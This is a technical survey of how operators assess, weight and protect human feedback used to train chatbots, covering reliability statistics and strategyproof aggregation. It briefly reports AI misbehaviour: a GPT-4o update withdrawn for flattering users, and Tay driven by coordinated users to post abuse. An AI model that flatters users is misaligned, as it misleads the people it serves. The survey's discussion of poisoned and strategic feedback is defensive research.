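# Judging and protecting human feedback in participatory AI

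## What participatory feedback is and how it reaches an AI system

In participatory AI, people outside the development team help shape how an AI system behaves. They include annotators paid by the task, ordinary users, volunteers and invited members of the public. Most of what they contribute is feedback. For example, a chatbot user taps a thumbs-up under an answer, a volunteer fixes a clumsy machine translation, or a panel of citizens discusses which decisions a benefits office may hand to software. Developers want this feedback because most people can recognise qualities such as helpfulness or tact in an answer, but nobody has a formula for them. However, some feedback is careless, wrong or hostile, and some honest feedback still makes the system worse. An operator that receives millions of ratings cannot check each one by hand.

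### How much say contributors have

A thumbs-up and a citizens' assembly both count as participation, though they give people very different amounts of influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) places projects on a scale of four modes. Developers may consult people, for example by asking them to rank options, or include them by letting them debate options that the developers have drawn up. They may also collaborate with people on candidate designs, or let them own the process by deciding both the procedure and the outcome. The scale derives from Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation in urban planning, which has eight rungs from manipulation to citizen control.

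Delgado and colleagues then coded 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, for instance its features or decision thresholds, and none let them rule out using AI. Of the 68 projects that asked people for preferences or values, 57 did so only once. These researchers had set out to involve people and wrote about it, so ordinary product development probably gives people less influence. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that participation at these companies gave members of the public no power to decide.

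*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) sorts participatory projects by purpose into three overlapping kinds. In the first, people help improve an algorithm's performance, usually through small tasks with fixed roles, such as labelling data. In the second, they help improve a design process through user studies or workshops. In the third, a community explores its needs together and may decide to drop the tool altogether. Ratings belong mostly to the first kind. One of the paper's examples of collective exploration is a project in which Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, then kept companies from getting the data. In Masakhane, a network that works on machine translation for African languages, over 400 people from more than 20 countries collected the language data, built the models, judged the output and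 voted on the agendas of their own meetings.

The degree of participation also determines who judges the feedback. Masakhane's members could object to one another's work. A person who taps a thumbs-up never sees the other ratings, and the company alone decides which ratings to use.

### Four forms of feedback

A rating is a person's judgment of an output, such as a thumbs up or down, a score out of five, or a choice between two answers. Typically, paid annotators following written guidelines supply the comparisons, and users supply the thumbs up or down. OpenAI has asked ChatGPT users for both. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's interface as of May 2023, which had a thumbs up or down with an optional text box and, after each regenerated answer, a question about whether the new one was better, worse or the same.

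A user, a volunteer editor or an expert hired by the company can suggest a correction by saying what was wrong with an output or supplying a replacement. Corrections give developers more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but take more work to check.

Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products defines explicit feedback as information that a user intentionally provides to improve the system, and implicit feedback as information that the system collects from the user's actions. For example, the code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that proposes a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model behind it on which suggestions people accept and which they reject. Developers can also infer feedback from follow-up messages. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*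 (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The user wants a better answer, but developers can also treat the complaint as a negative judgement of the previous one. Birhane and colleagues hold that to participate "requires knowing that one is participating". By that standard, much implicit feedback is not participation, although it changes systems just as ratings do.

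Public deliberation is the slowest form. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, bring its members together with experts to discuss trade-offs, and let them change their minds. The result is a recommendation in words, which someone at the company or agency must then turn into instructions for annotators, training examples or limits on use. An assembly that debates ready-made options reaches at most the second mode, inclusion, on the scale of Delgado and colleagues.

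### One thumbs-up, from click to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord, likes the draft and taps the thumbs-up. The operator logs the click together with its context. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it. This protects the user but makes it harder to judge ratings by the rater's record, because the operator can no longer tell which ratings came from the same person. It would have to assess that record before removing the link.

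The next step is to filter the feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. They trained a model on some of the ratings, had it predict the rest, and dropped a user's ratings when too many of them, as a share, disagreed with the predictions. They wanted to build a reward model, which learns from ratings to predict which outputs people will approve of. Its accuracy was 80.7 percent with the raw ratings and 82.0 percent after filtering.

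Pooling with other data made a bigger difference. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8 percent, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2 percent. Part of that advantage probably comes from the test, which used messages on which three annotators had agreed, because crowdworkers' labels predict other annotators' labels well.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, pooled feedback differently. They used the heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1 percent of messages receive. In the training data, they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent and counted every message without one as a negative, so a satisfied user who left no heart is counted the same as an annoyed one. They trained a separate reward model on this data and combined it with two others,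 trained on annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

A reward model that learns from comparisons usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score, the reward r, and assumes that for any two answers a and b

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. (A lone thumbs-up or heart comes with no second answer to compare, so Han and colleagues had their model predict the chance of a heart.) The developers then have the chatbot write several answers to each prompt, score them with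 the reward model, and make the high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to how it behaved before.

The formula uses only how often a beat b, so a 60 to 40 split produces the same scores whether six people in ten prefer a or everyone prefers a and four in five clicked at random. Ratings to which the model assigned a low probability also have the largest effect. If the model already gives a 95 percent chance that a wins, then in ordinary training a vote for b shifts the gap between the scores nineteen times as much as a vote for a.

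Direct preference methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, don't use a separate reward model. The developers keep a frozen copy of the starting chatbot and score each answer by how much more probable the chatbot in training makes it than the frozen copy does. They put these scores into the same formula, so each comparison adjusts the chatbot itself, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This saves a step, but it leaves the developers without a way to score the messages that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with a different direct method, which makes liked messages more probable and disliked ones less probable. They measured word overlap with replies written by members of the lab. A small version of BlenderBot scored 16.5 before the new training, 15.2 after training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down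 ratings, and 16.8 after training through a reward model built from such ratings. The gaps are small, and a method that does badly with sparse thumbs ratings may do well with plentiful comparisons.

The new model is then tested. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists offline evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company looks at their usage and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User approval is therefore used twice, first as training material and then as evidence for release. A bias in it can go undetected both times, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users. The time before release varies considerably. Cursor has described a training loop that produces a new version of its coding model every five hours, which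 leaves people little time to notice a problem.

Some corrections take effect without any training. When a volunteer changes a pharmacy's opening hours in a database that a chatbot consults, the chatbot's next answer about them changes too. Edits to a shared glossary, or to the written instructions a model receives before each conversation, work the same way. Microsoft advises designers to consider telling users whether their feedback takes effect immediately. A false entry can do harm within minutes, though an editor can find and delete it. A false rating takes longer to have an effect and is harder to undo. Once developers have trained a model on it, deleting the rating from the log does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they must retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

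### Four ways feedback can go wrong

Careless feedback carries little or no information. For example, a paid annotator near the end of a shift might pick the left-hand answer twenty times in a row without reading either one. If the answers appear in random order, these choices don't systematically favour either answer, and the operator can reduce their effect by collecting more ratings. The operator can also detect careless annotators with gold items, which are test questions whose answers it already knows.

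Collecting more ratings does not correct a mistake that raters share. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and one of them may honestly give a chatbot a low rating for denying it. Adding a thousand raters with the same belief would only make the wrong answer look more certain. To correct this kind of mistake, the operator needs a source other than the ratings, such as an expert or a reliable document.

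A malicious contributor wants the system to behave in ways its operator and other users would reject. The owner of a restaurant might open thirty accounts and mark down every answer that recommends the place across the street. Such a person reads attentively, so they would pass the gold items. The operator has to limit how much any one person or cluster of accounts can change, and look for coordination. In 2016, coordinated users got the chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its launch.

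Feedback can also be sincere but harmful. For example, someone might show a chatbot a weak business plan, mark down an answer that finds the hole in the budget, and give a thumbs-up to one that praises the plan. This contributor is attentive and truthful about what pleased them, so screening contributors is useless, and the operator has to change what it measures and rewards. Han and colleagues ran into this problem with refusals. Users seldom put a heart on a message that declines a request, even when declining is right, and as a result the reward model sometimes marked down proper refusals. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score instead.

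Operators cannot see why someone clicked, which makes it harder to choose a remedy. A thumbs-down on a correct answer may come from a distracted user, a misinformed one, a competitor, or someone who disliked the tone. Ratings may also be strategic. For example, a user who thinks an answer deserves three stars may give it one to lower an average of four. The log looks the same whatever the reason. The filter that Xu and colleagues used removes people whose ratings are "too noisy or adversarial" but does not distinguish noisy raters from adversarial ones.

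A user's bad conduct elsewhere in a conversation is also a poor guide to the intent behind their feedback. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial when a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of all conversations. In those conversations, crowdworkers judged as good 80.9 percent of the chatbot messages that users had liked, 76.6 percent of those they had not rated, and 50.0 percent of those they had marked inappropriate. People who baited or abused the chatbot still seem to have rated it more or less honestly, so an operator that threw out all their ratings would lose a good deal of useful feedback.

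### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can prove what a method guarantees if contributors behave as the theory assumes. In an audit, new judges re-examine ratings that a project has already collected. This measures disagreement well, but it often leaves open who was right and rarely shows why contributors gave the ratings they did. Experimenters who plant bad feedback know the intent behind it and can measure its effect on the trained model, but real attackers may have less access or more patience. Deployed systems provide evidence of actual harm, but usually after several changes at once, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from feedback. Surveys and interviews with contributors are the best sources on motives and working conditions, though people may not be willing to tell a researcher everything.

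## Statistical methods for estimating how reliable a contributor is

An operator that cannot check every rating can check a few from each contributor to estimate how reliable that contributor is. Statisticians developed many of the methods to assess doctors, survey respondents and people who code television programmes, and crowdsourcing researchers later adopted them. The three basic checks compare a contributor's answers with known answers, with the same contributor's earlier answers, and with other people's answers.

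### Gold items

Operators mix gold items, which are test questions with known answers, with ordinary questions so that contributors can't tell which is which. For example, an operator might ask whether 102 or 112 is the better reply to "What is 17 times 6?" The share of gold items that contributors get right estimates their accuracy. If it is low, the operator can stop sending them work or discard what they have done, as Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Trustworthy human computation*.

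Short tests give rough estimates. A contributor who gets 20 of 25 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 80 percent with a standard error of 8 points, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. Halving that range takes 100 gold items, and the time people spend on them produces no new feedback.

In a test with two choices, someone who guesses scores about 50 percent. A score near zero therefore means the person knows the answer and reports the opposite, out of malice or by mistake. Kashima and colleagues mention workers who ticked "porn" for web pages when the instructions told them to tick "not porn". An operator that notices this can reverse their answers and use them, whereas random answers are useless even when reversed.

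Gold items need answers that nobody could reasonably dispute, so they are usually easier than the questions the operator cares about. Someone who can spot an arithmetic error may still be a poor judge of whether a condolence letter is tactful. Kashima and colleagues similarly argue that a contributor's past record may not carry over from a task in English to one in Chinese.

### Repeated items

The operator can also show people the same comparison twice, some days apart, and see whether they choose the same answer. The second showing should swap the answers' positions, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent. This check doesn't require a known correct answer, so it is useful for matters of taste.

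Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out what repetition can reveal. They assume that a contributor pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. Even attentive people sometimes change their minds, which they do with probability δ/2. Then

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1 and a contributor repeats 86 percent of their choices, η is 0.8, so the person paid attention to four comparisons in five.

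The usual alternative is to have an expert re-rate some of the contributor's work. This works badly when the two answers being compared are about equally good, because even careful contributors and experts will often disagree. Liu and colleagues calculated that, in three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 ratings per contributor to tell a fully attentive contributor from a less attentive one, even with an ideal test. For someone who produces 1,000 ratings a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, which defeats much of the purpose of using a contributor instead of the expert.

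According to Liu and colleagues, repetition needs fewer ratings over a wide range of conditions, especially when most comparisons are close. But they use the same δ for every comparison, and people probably change their minds more often on close ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in only 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the project tested its models only on the strong ones. The sample is small, and the formula doesn't fit exactly because the scale also had an "about the same" option. Still, an operator that set δ to zero would infer from 68 percent that these people had paid attention to about a third of the comparisons.

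Some inconsistency comes from the question itself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated and near-identical items in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In one dataset, a contributor rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The user had typed "Hello" and the chatbot had greeted them back, which is hard to have a firm opinion about. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were, and 16.7 percent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The paper reports that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

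Consistency also doesn't show that a contributor is answering the right question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes a consistency test. A shop owner who always rates a competitor too low also passes.

Removing inconsistent contributors can change the results considerably. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of contributors gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent contributors reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost every prompt 100 is bound to be consistent, which may explain some of the 13.2-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

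### Agreement with other people

When several people have rated the same items, comparing their ratings is the check that takes the least work. However, the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. If two people each mark 90 percent of a chatbot's answers acceptable at random, without reading them, they will still agree on about 82 percent of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

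Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the two people above agree on 91 percent of the answers, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. If each had used both labels half the time, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 91 percent would give a kappa of 0.82.

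Cohen's kappa covers two people who rate the same items. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha when there are more people and not all of them rate every item, as is usual with chatbot feedback. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. For plain labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For star ratings, it is often the squared difference, so a disagreement between one and five stars counts sixteen times as much as one between four and five. If D_o is 1 and D_e is 4, alpha is 0.75. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

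Neither formula compares the ratings with a correct answer, so a high value doesn't prove that the raters are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team at UCLA that sorted television shows by how violent they were and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They had applied the rules consistently, but the rules didn't match what most viewers mean by violence. Raters may also agree because they all favour the longer answer, because they share a false belief, or because one person is using several accounts.

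### Weighing votes by accuracy

Once the operator has an estimate of each contributor's accuracy, it can give the better ones more weight. Suppose three people judge whether an answer is acceptable, and that before they vote the operator thinks either verdict equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A contributor who is 90 percent accurate says that it is acceptable. That vote has a probability of 0.9 if the answer is acceptable and 0.1 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 9. Two contributors who are 60 percent accurate say that it is not acceptable. Each of their votes has a probability of 0.4 if the answer is acceptable and 0.6 if it is not, which multiplies the odds by 2/3. The result is

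9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8, so the answer is probably acceptable although the majority says no.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, which is how *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) presents it. A contributor with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is 90 percent accurate, 0.4 at 60 percent and zero at 50 percent. Below 50 percent the weight is negative, so a vote for one side counts as evidence for the other.

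### The Dawid-Skene model

Operators rarely have enough gold items to measure everyone's accuracy. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate it without any known answers. They wanted more reliable diagnoses from several doctors who had examined the same patients.

Patterns of agreement between contributors contain the information needed to estimate their accuracies. The more accurate a contributor is, the more often they agree with others who are also better than chance. Suppose the three contributors from the example, with accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 percent, make independent errors that are equally common in both directions. The best one will agree with each of the others on 58 percent of items, while the other two will agree with each other on only 52 percent. An operator can calculate the accuracies from these rates.

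Dawid and Skene's model has an unknown true label for each item and an error matrix for each contributor, which lists how likely the person is to give each answer for each true label. For example, a lenient contributor might call 95 percent of acceptable items acceptable, but also 40 percent of unacceptable ones. An approval from this person multiplies the odds that an item is acceptable by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. A rejection divides the odds by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12, because this person seldom rejects acceptable items.

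The operator doesn't know the labels or the matrices, so it estimates them in turn:

1. It starts with a guess at each item's true label, usually from the votes. If two of three people said "acceptable", the item starts with a probability of 2/3 of being acceptable.
2. It treats these probabilities as if they were correct and fills in each contributor's error matrix. The entry for true label t and answer k is the share of k among that person's answers, with each item weighted by its current probability of being t. The operator also averages the probabilities over all items to estimate how common each label is.
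3. It uses the matrices to calculate new probabilities for each item, as in the worked example. For each possible label, it multiplies how common the label is by the matrix entries for the answers people gave, and then scales the results so that they add up to one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization. No round makes the recorded answers less likely under the model. However, *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that the result is only locally optimal, so a different starting guess may lead to a better solution.

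The method also needs a lot of data. An error matrix has two unknown numbers per contributor when there are two labels, six when there are three, and twenty when there are five. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full matrix often overfits small datasets, capturing accidents in the data. A simpler version gives each contributor a single accuracy. Even then, distinguishing 52 percent agreement from the 50 percent expected from guessing takes about 2,500 shared items, more than many contributors ever rate.

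### Difficult items and spammers

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard, so it underestimates contributors who happened to get difficult ones. GLAD, a model from 2009, estimates the difficulty of each item along with the true labels and the contributors' abilities. The probability of a correct answer is sigmoid(a × b), where a is the person's ability and b is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 1 has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly when b = 3 and a 55 percent chance when b = 0.2. Someone with an ability of 2 is right almost every time on the easier item, so a correct answer to it is little help in telling the two people apart.

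MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a 2013 method for dealing with spammers, treats each answer as either the true label or spam. Each contributor has their own probability of spamming and their own pattern of spam answers, such as always choosing the first option. The model of Liu and colleagues is similar, but its inattentive contributors answer by flipping a fair coin.

### Reliability scores in preference training

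*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to chatbot training, using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared pairs of answers. Annotators could prefer either answer or call a tie, so pure guessing would give a reliability score of about 0.33. The average score was 0.646, and most people scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had rated very few pairs, so an operator that dismissed everyone with a low score would mostly dismiss newcomers.

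They then used the estimated labels for training and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, this raised the win rate of a chatbot based on Llama 3 from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. The win rate of a second chatbot, based on Qwen2.5, fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from estimating which annotators are reliable, because dropping contested comparisons may explain part of it. The method classed 29 percent of the MultiPref comparisons as ties and left them out of training, compared with 12 percent when votes counted equally. It also helped in most tests on a second dataset without annotator identities, where Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record as a stand-in for the person. They argue that the positions still reflect real differences in how people rated, but dropping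 contested comparisons may explain part of the improvement there too.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates one reliability score per annotator while the chatbot is training. It combines this score with the probability that the chatbot gives to the annotator's recorded choice to estimate how likely the rating is to be correct. Suppose an annotator is 90 percent reliable, but the chatbot gives their choice a probability of only 5 percent. The odds that the rating is correct are 9 × (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32. Training still moves the chatbot towards the recorded choice, but less than a third as strongly as ordinary training would.

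On MultiPref, this method raised a Llama 3 chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses another AI model as judge, from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. When Cao and colleagues added random errors to copies of a dataset, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, though random errors are the easy case. Their proof that the method finds the true reliabilities assumes that the chatbot's probabilities match people's preferences. They acknowledge that the method might fail with a badly misaligned starting model, which could give high confidence to wrong ratings. The same problem could arise on a single topic, such as when the chatbot is confidently wrong about a drug dose and the few pharmacists who object look unreliable.

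A contributor may also be reliable on some comparisons and not on others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a weight w between 0 and 1 to each comparison instead of each person. The probability of the recorded choice is 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m, where m is the probability that this choice reflects the true preference minus the probability that it doesn't. At w = 1, the rating has its normal effect on training. At w = 1/2, the probability is 1/2 for any m, so the rating has no effect. Below 1/2, the effect is reversed.

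### Assumptions behind the scores

Most of these methods assume that contributors make errors independently, that they are mostly better than chance, that their behaviour is stable, and that each question has one right answer.

Independence fails when people copy each other, share a misconception or use the same AI tool, and it fails completely when one person runs several accounts. In the earlier example, a contributor who is 90 percent accurate says that an answer is acceptable, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. Suppose six accounts, each 60 percent accurate, say that it is not. If their votes are treated as independent, they multiply the odds against the answer by 1.5 to the sixth power, or 11.4, and the probability that it is acceptable falls to 0.44. But if one person runs all six accounts and votes the same way with each, the six votes contain no more information than one and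 should count once. The odds are then 9 × (2/3) = 6, and the probability is 0.86.

Copying does even more damage when the operator estimates accuracy from agreement. Suppose there are no gold items and three accounts, one belonging to the 90 percent contributor and two belonging to the same 60 percent contributor. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with the better contributor 58 percent of the time. The best-fitting Dawid-Skene solution estimates the copies' accuracy at 100 percent and the better contributor's at 58 percent. A few dozen gold items would probably expose the error. Some later models allow for correlated contributors, as Kashima and colleagues note, but the operator still has to find out which accounts belong together.

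The method also fails when most contributors are worse than chance. Three contributors with accuracies of 10, 40 and 40 percent agree with each other as often as three with accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 percent, so the same data fit two opposite sets of true labels. The operator chooses between them by assuming that most people are usually right. That is reasonable for spotting spelling mistakes, but not for questions on which a false belief is common. On those questions, the few people who know better get low scores, and adding contributors makes the majority vote less accurate. If everyone is 60 percent accurate and errors are independent, a majority vote of five people is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If everyone is 40 percent accurate, the vote of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time. Gold items on the same subject can correct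 this if the operator knows the answers.

Behaviour can change for innocent reasons, such as tiredness or a new topic, or on purpose. For example, a contributor could answer 200 easy questions correctly and then lie about ten answers that mention their employer. Even if the operator recognised all ten as errors, their measured accuracy would be 200 out of 210, or 95 percent, and each lie would be weighted as if the odds of it being correct were 20 to 1. It would take eight honest contributors with 60 percent accuracy to outweigh one such vote. GLAD gives less credit for easy items, but it still assigns each person a single fixed ability.

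An operator can keep separate scores for different subjects, give recent answers more weight, and draw gold items from the topics that someone would want to manipulate. It can also cap the weight of any one person's vote. If it treats nobody as more than 80 percent accurate, a vote counts at most 4 to 1, and four honest contributors are enough to outweigh it. The cap also reduces the influence of real experts. In the first worked example, it would lower the probability that the answer is acceptable from 0.80 to 0.64.

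Finally, many questions about chatbots have no single right answer. Kraus and Kroll contrast counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake, with identifying sexist language, where the judgment depends on people's experience and beliefs. Suppose that 70 percent of contributors always prefer short answers and 30 percent always prefer detailed ones. A Dawid-Skene analysis with two labels would treat the majority's choice as the truth, give the minority an accuracy near zero, and count each of their votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the short one. Huang and colleagues say that their estimated preference is meant to summarise differing views, not impose one correct answer, but their calculation also gives lower scores to people who regularly disagree with the majority. Repeated items would show that both groups are attentive, which would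 give the operator a reason to look for a difference in taste before discarding anyone's ratings.

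## Theory of incentives: when contributors gain by misreporting

A contributor can be careful, competent and sure of what they want, and still have a reason to misreport it. Suppose a company asks five people how blunt its chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the mean of their answers. Their ideals are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, so honest answers give 5.4. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.0, which is closer to their ideal. This is strategic feedback, in which someone with an ordinary preference exaggerates it to bring the result closer to what they want.

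Reliability scores may miss this exaggeration, because the person would pass the gold items and report 10 again next week. The 10 disagrees with the other four reports, but so would an honest 10 from someone who wants a very blunt chatbot. The exaggeration is even harder to detect in comparisons. A person whose ideal is 7 and a person whose ideal is 10 would both pick a reply with bluntness 6 over one with bluntness 3. Their choices differ only on pairs such as 6 and 9.

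Pooling comparisons also gives annotators an incentive to misreport. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their comparisons. It links the problem to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same way if every pair appears equally often.

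For example, suppose three people each compare four drafts in every possible pair. Two of them rank the drafts A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Draft A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the third person falsifies two of their six answers, pretending to prefer the weak drafts C and D to A, then A wins only 6 and B comes first. An operator might notice the false answers here, because the other two people disagree with both, but not in a dataset where each pair has a single rating.

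### Mean and median

If the company uses the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, the result is 5 whether the last person reports 7 or 10. The person whose ideal is 4 could move the median only by reporting more than 5, which would move it further from 4. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. On a single scale, the median is strategyproof as long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. By contrast, a single voter can move the mean anywhere, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. If the scale had no upper limit, the last person could report 15 and get a mean of exactly 7.

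Small details, such as an even number of reports, can break the protection. If the person whose ideal is 4 drops out, the two middle reports are 5 and 6, and the usual convention is to average them, which gives 5.5. The person who wants 6 can then report 7 and get exactly 6. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes this incentive.

### Preferences with many dimensions

People also care about the length, warmth, humour and caution of a chatbot's answers. The company could take a separate median for each (the coordinate-wise median). Gravin and Jia (2025) state in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* that this rule is strategyproof in any number of dimensions if people want the result to be as close as possible to their ideal point. They prove that the total straight-line distance between the result and people's ideal points is always less than 1.55 times the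 smallest possible total.

However, a rule that stops individuals from gaining by misreporting may not stop groups. Suppose one person wants only humour, another only detail and a third only warmth, so their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is zero on every dimension, which is a distance of 1 from each ideal. The point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is 0.82 from each ideal, so all three would gain by agreeing to report that point instead of their true ideals.

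The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, would be this compromise if everyone reported honestly. A colluding minority can move the median only a limited distance. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions it is not even approximately strategyproof. For any factor, some arrangement of reports lets one person get that many times closer to their ideal by lying. Such arrangements are unusual. When many reports come independently from a smooth distribution, the possible gain has a limit that depends on the distribution. The researchers also warn of a vicious cycle, because people gain most from lying when they shift their reports towards the most polarised dimension. If everyone does this, the other dimensions stop affecting the result.

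Using separate medians also requires that the company can adjust each quality without affecting the others. Often it can't, since a chatbot that mentions every caveat will not be brief. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, study an extreme case, in which the outcome must lie on a curved boundary such as the surface of a sphere. Each person wants the outcome to be as far as possible in their own preferred direction. The only strategyproof rule that respects unanimous agreement is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite outcome. If the rule may also choose points inside the sphere, a weighted average of everyone's favourite points is strategyproof. People report only a direction, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

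### Strategyproof preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training on comparisons. In its model, k labelers each judge n pairs of outputs. Labeler i gives an output the reward θ_i · φ, where φ lists d known features of the output and θ_i is the weight the labeler gives each one. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic labeler picks a false θ_i and answers every comparison according to it, so their answers are as consistent as an honest labeler's.

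Training produces a policy π, which determines what the system outputs, and J_i(π) is labeler i's expected reward from it. A method is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, any data D_−i from the others and any false θ_i,

E[J_i(π(D_i*, D_−i))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_−i))]

D_i* is the labeler's truthful data and D̃_i is the data they produce with the false θ_i. The method is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise the expected reward by at most ε.

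Existing methods such as Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF are not strategyproof (Proposition 3.3). Both are designed for people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of welfare W, the labelers' average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. In an example adapted from the proof, one labeler cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Reply a scores 1/2 on both qualities, while reply b scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, a wins with a total reward of 1 against 3/4. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the reported total for a falls to 1/2 and b wins. The first labeler's true reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other's falls from 1/2 to 0.

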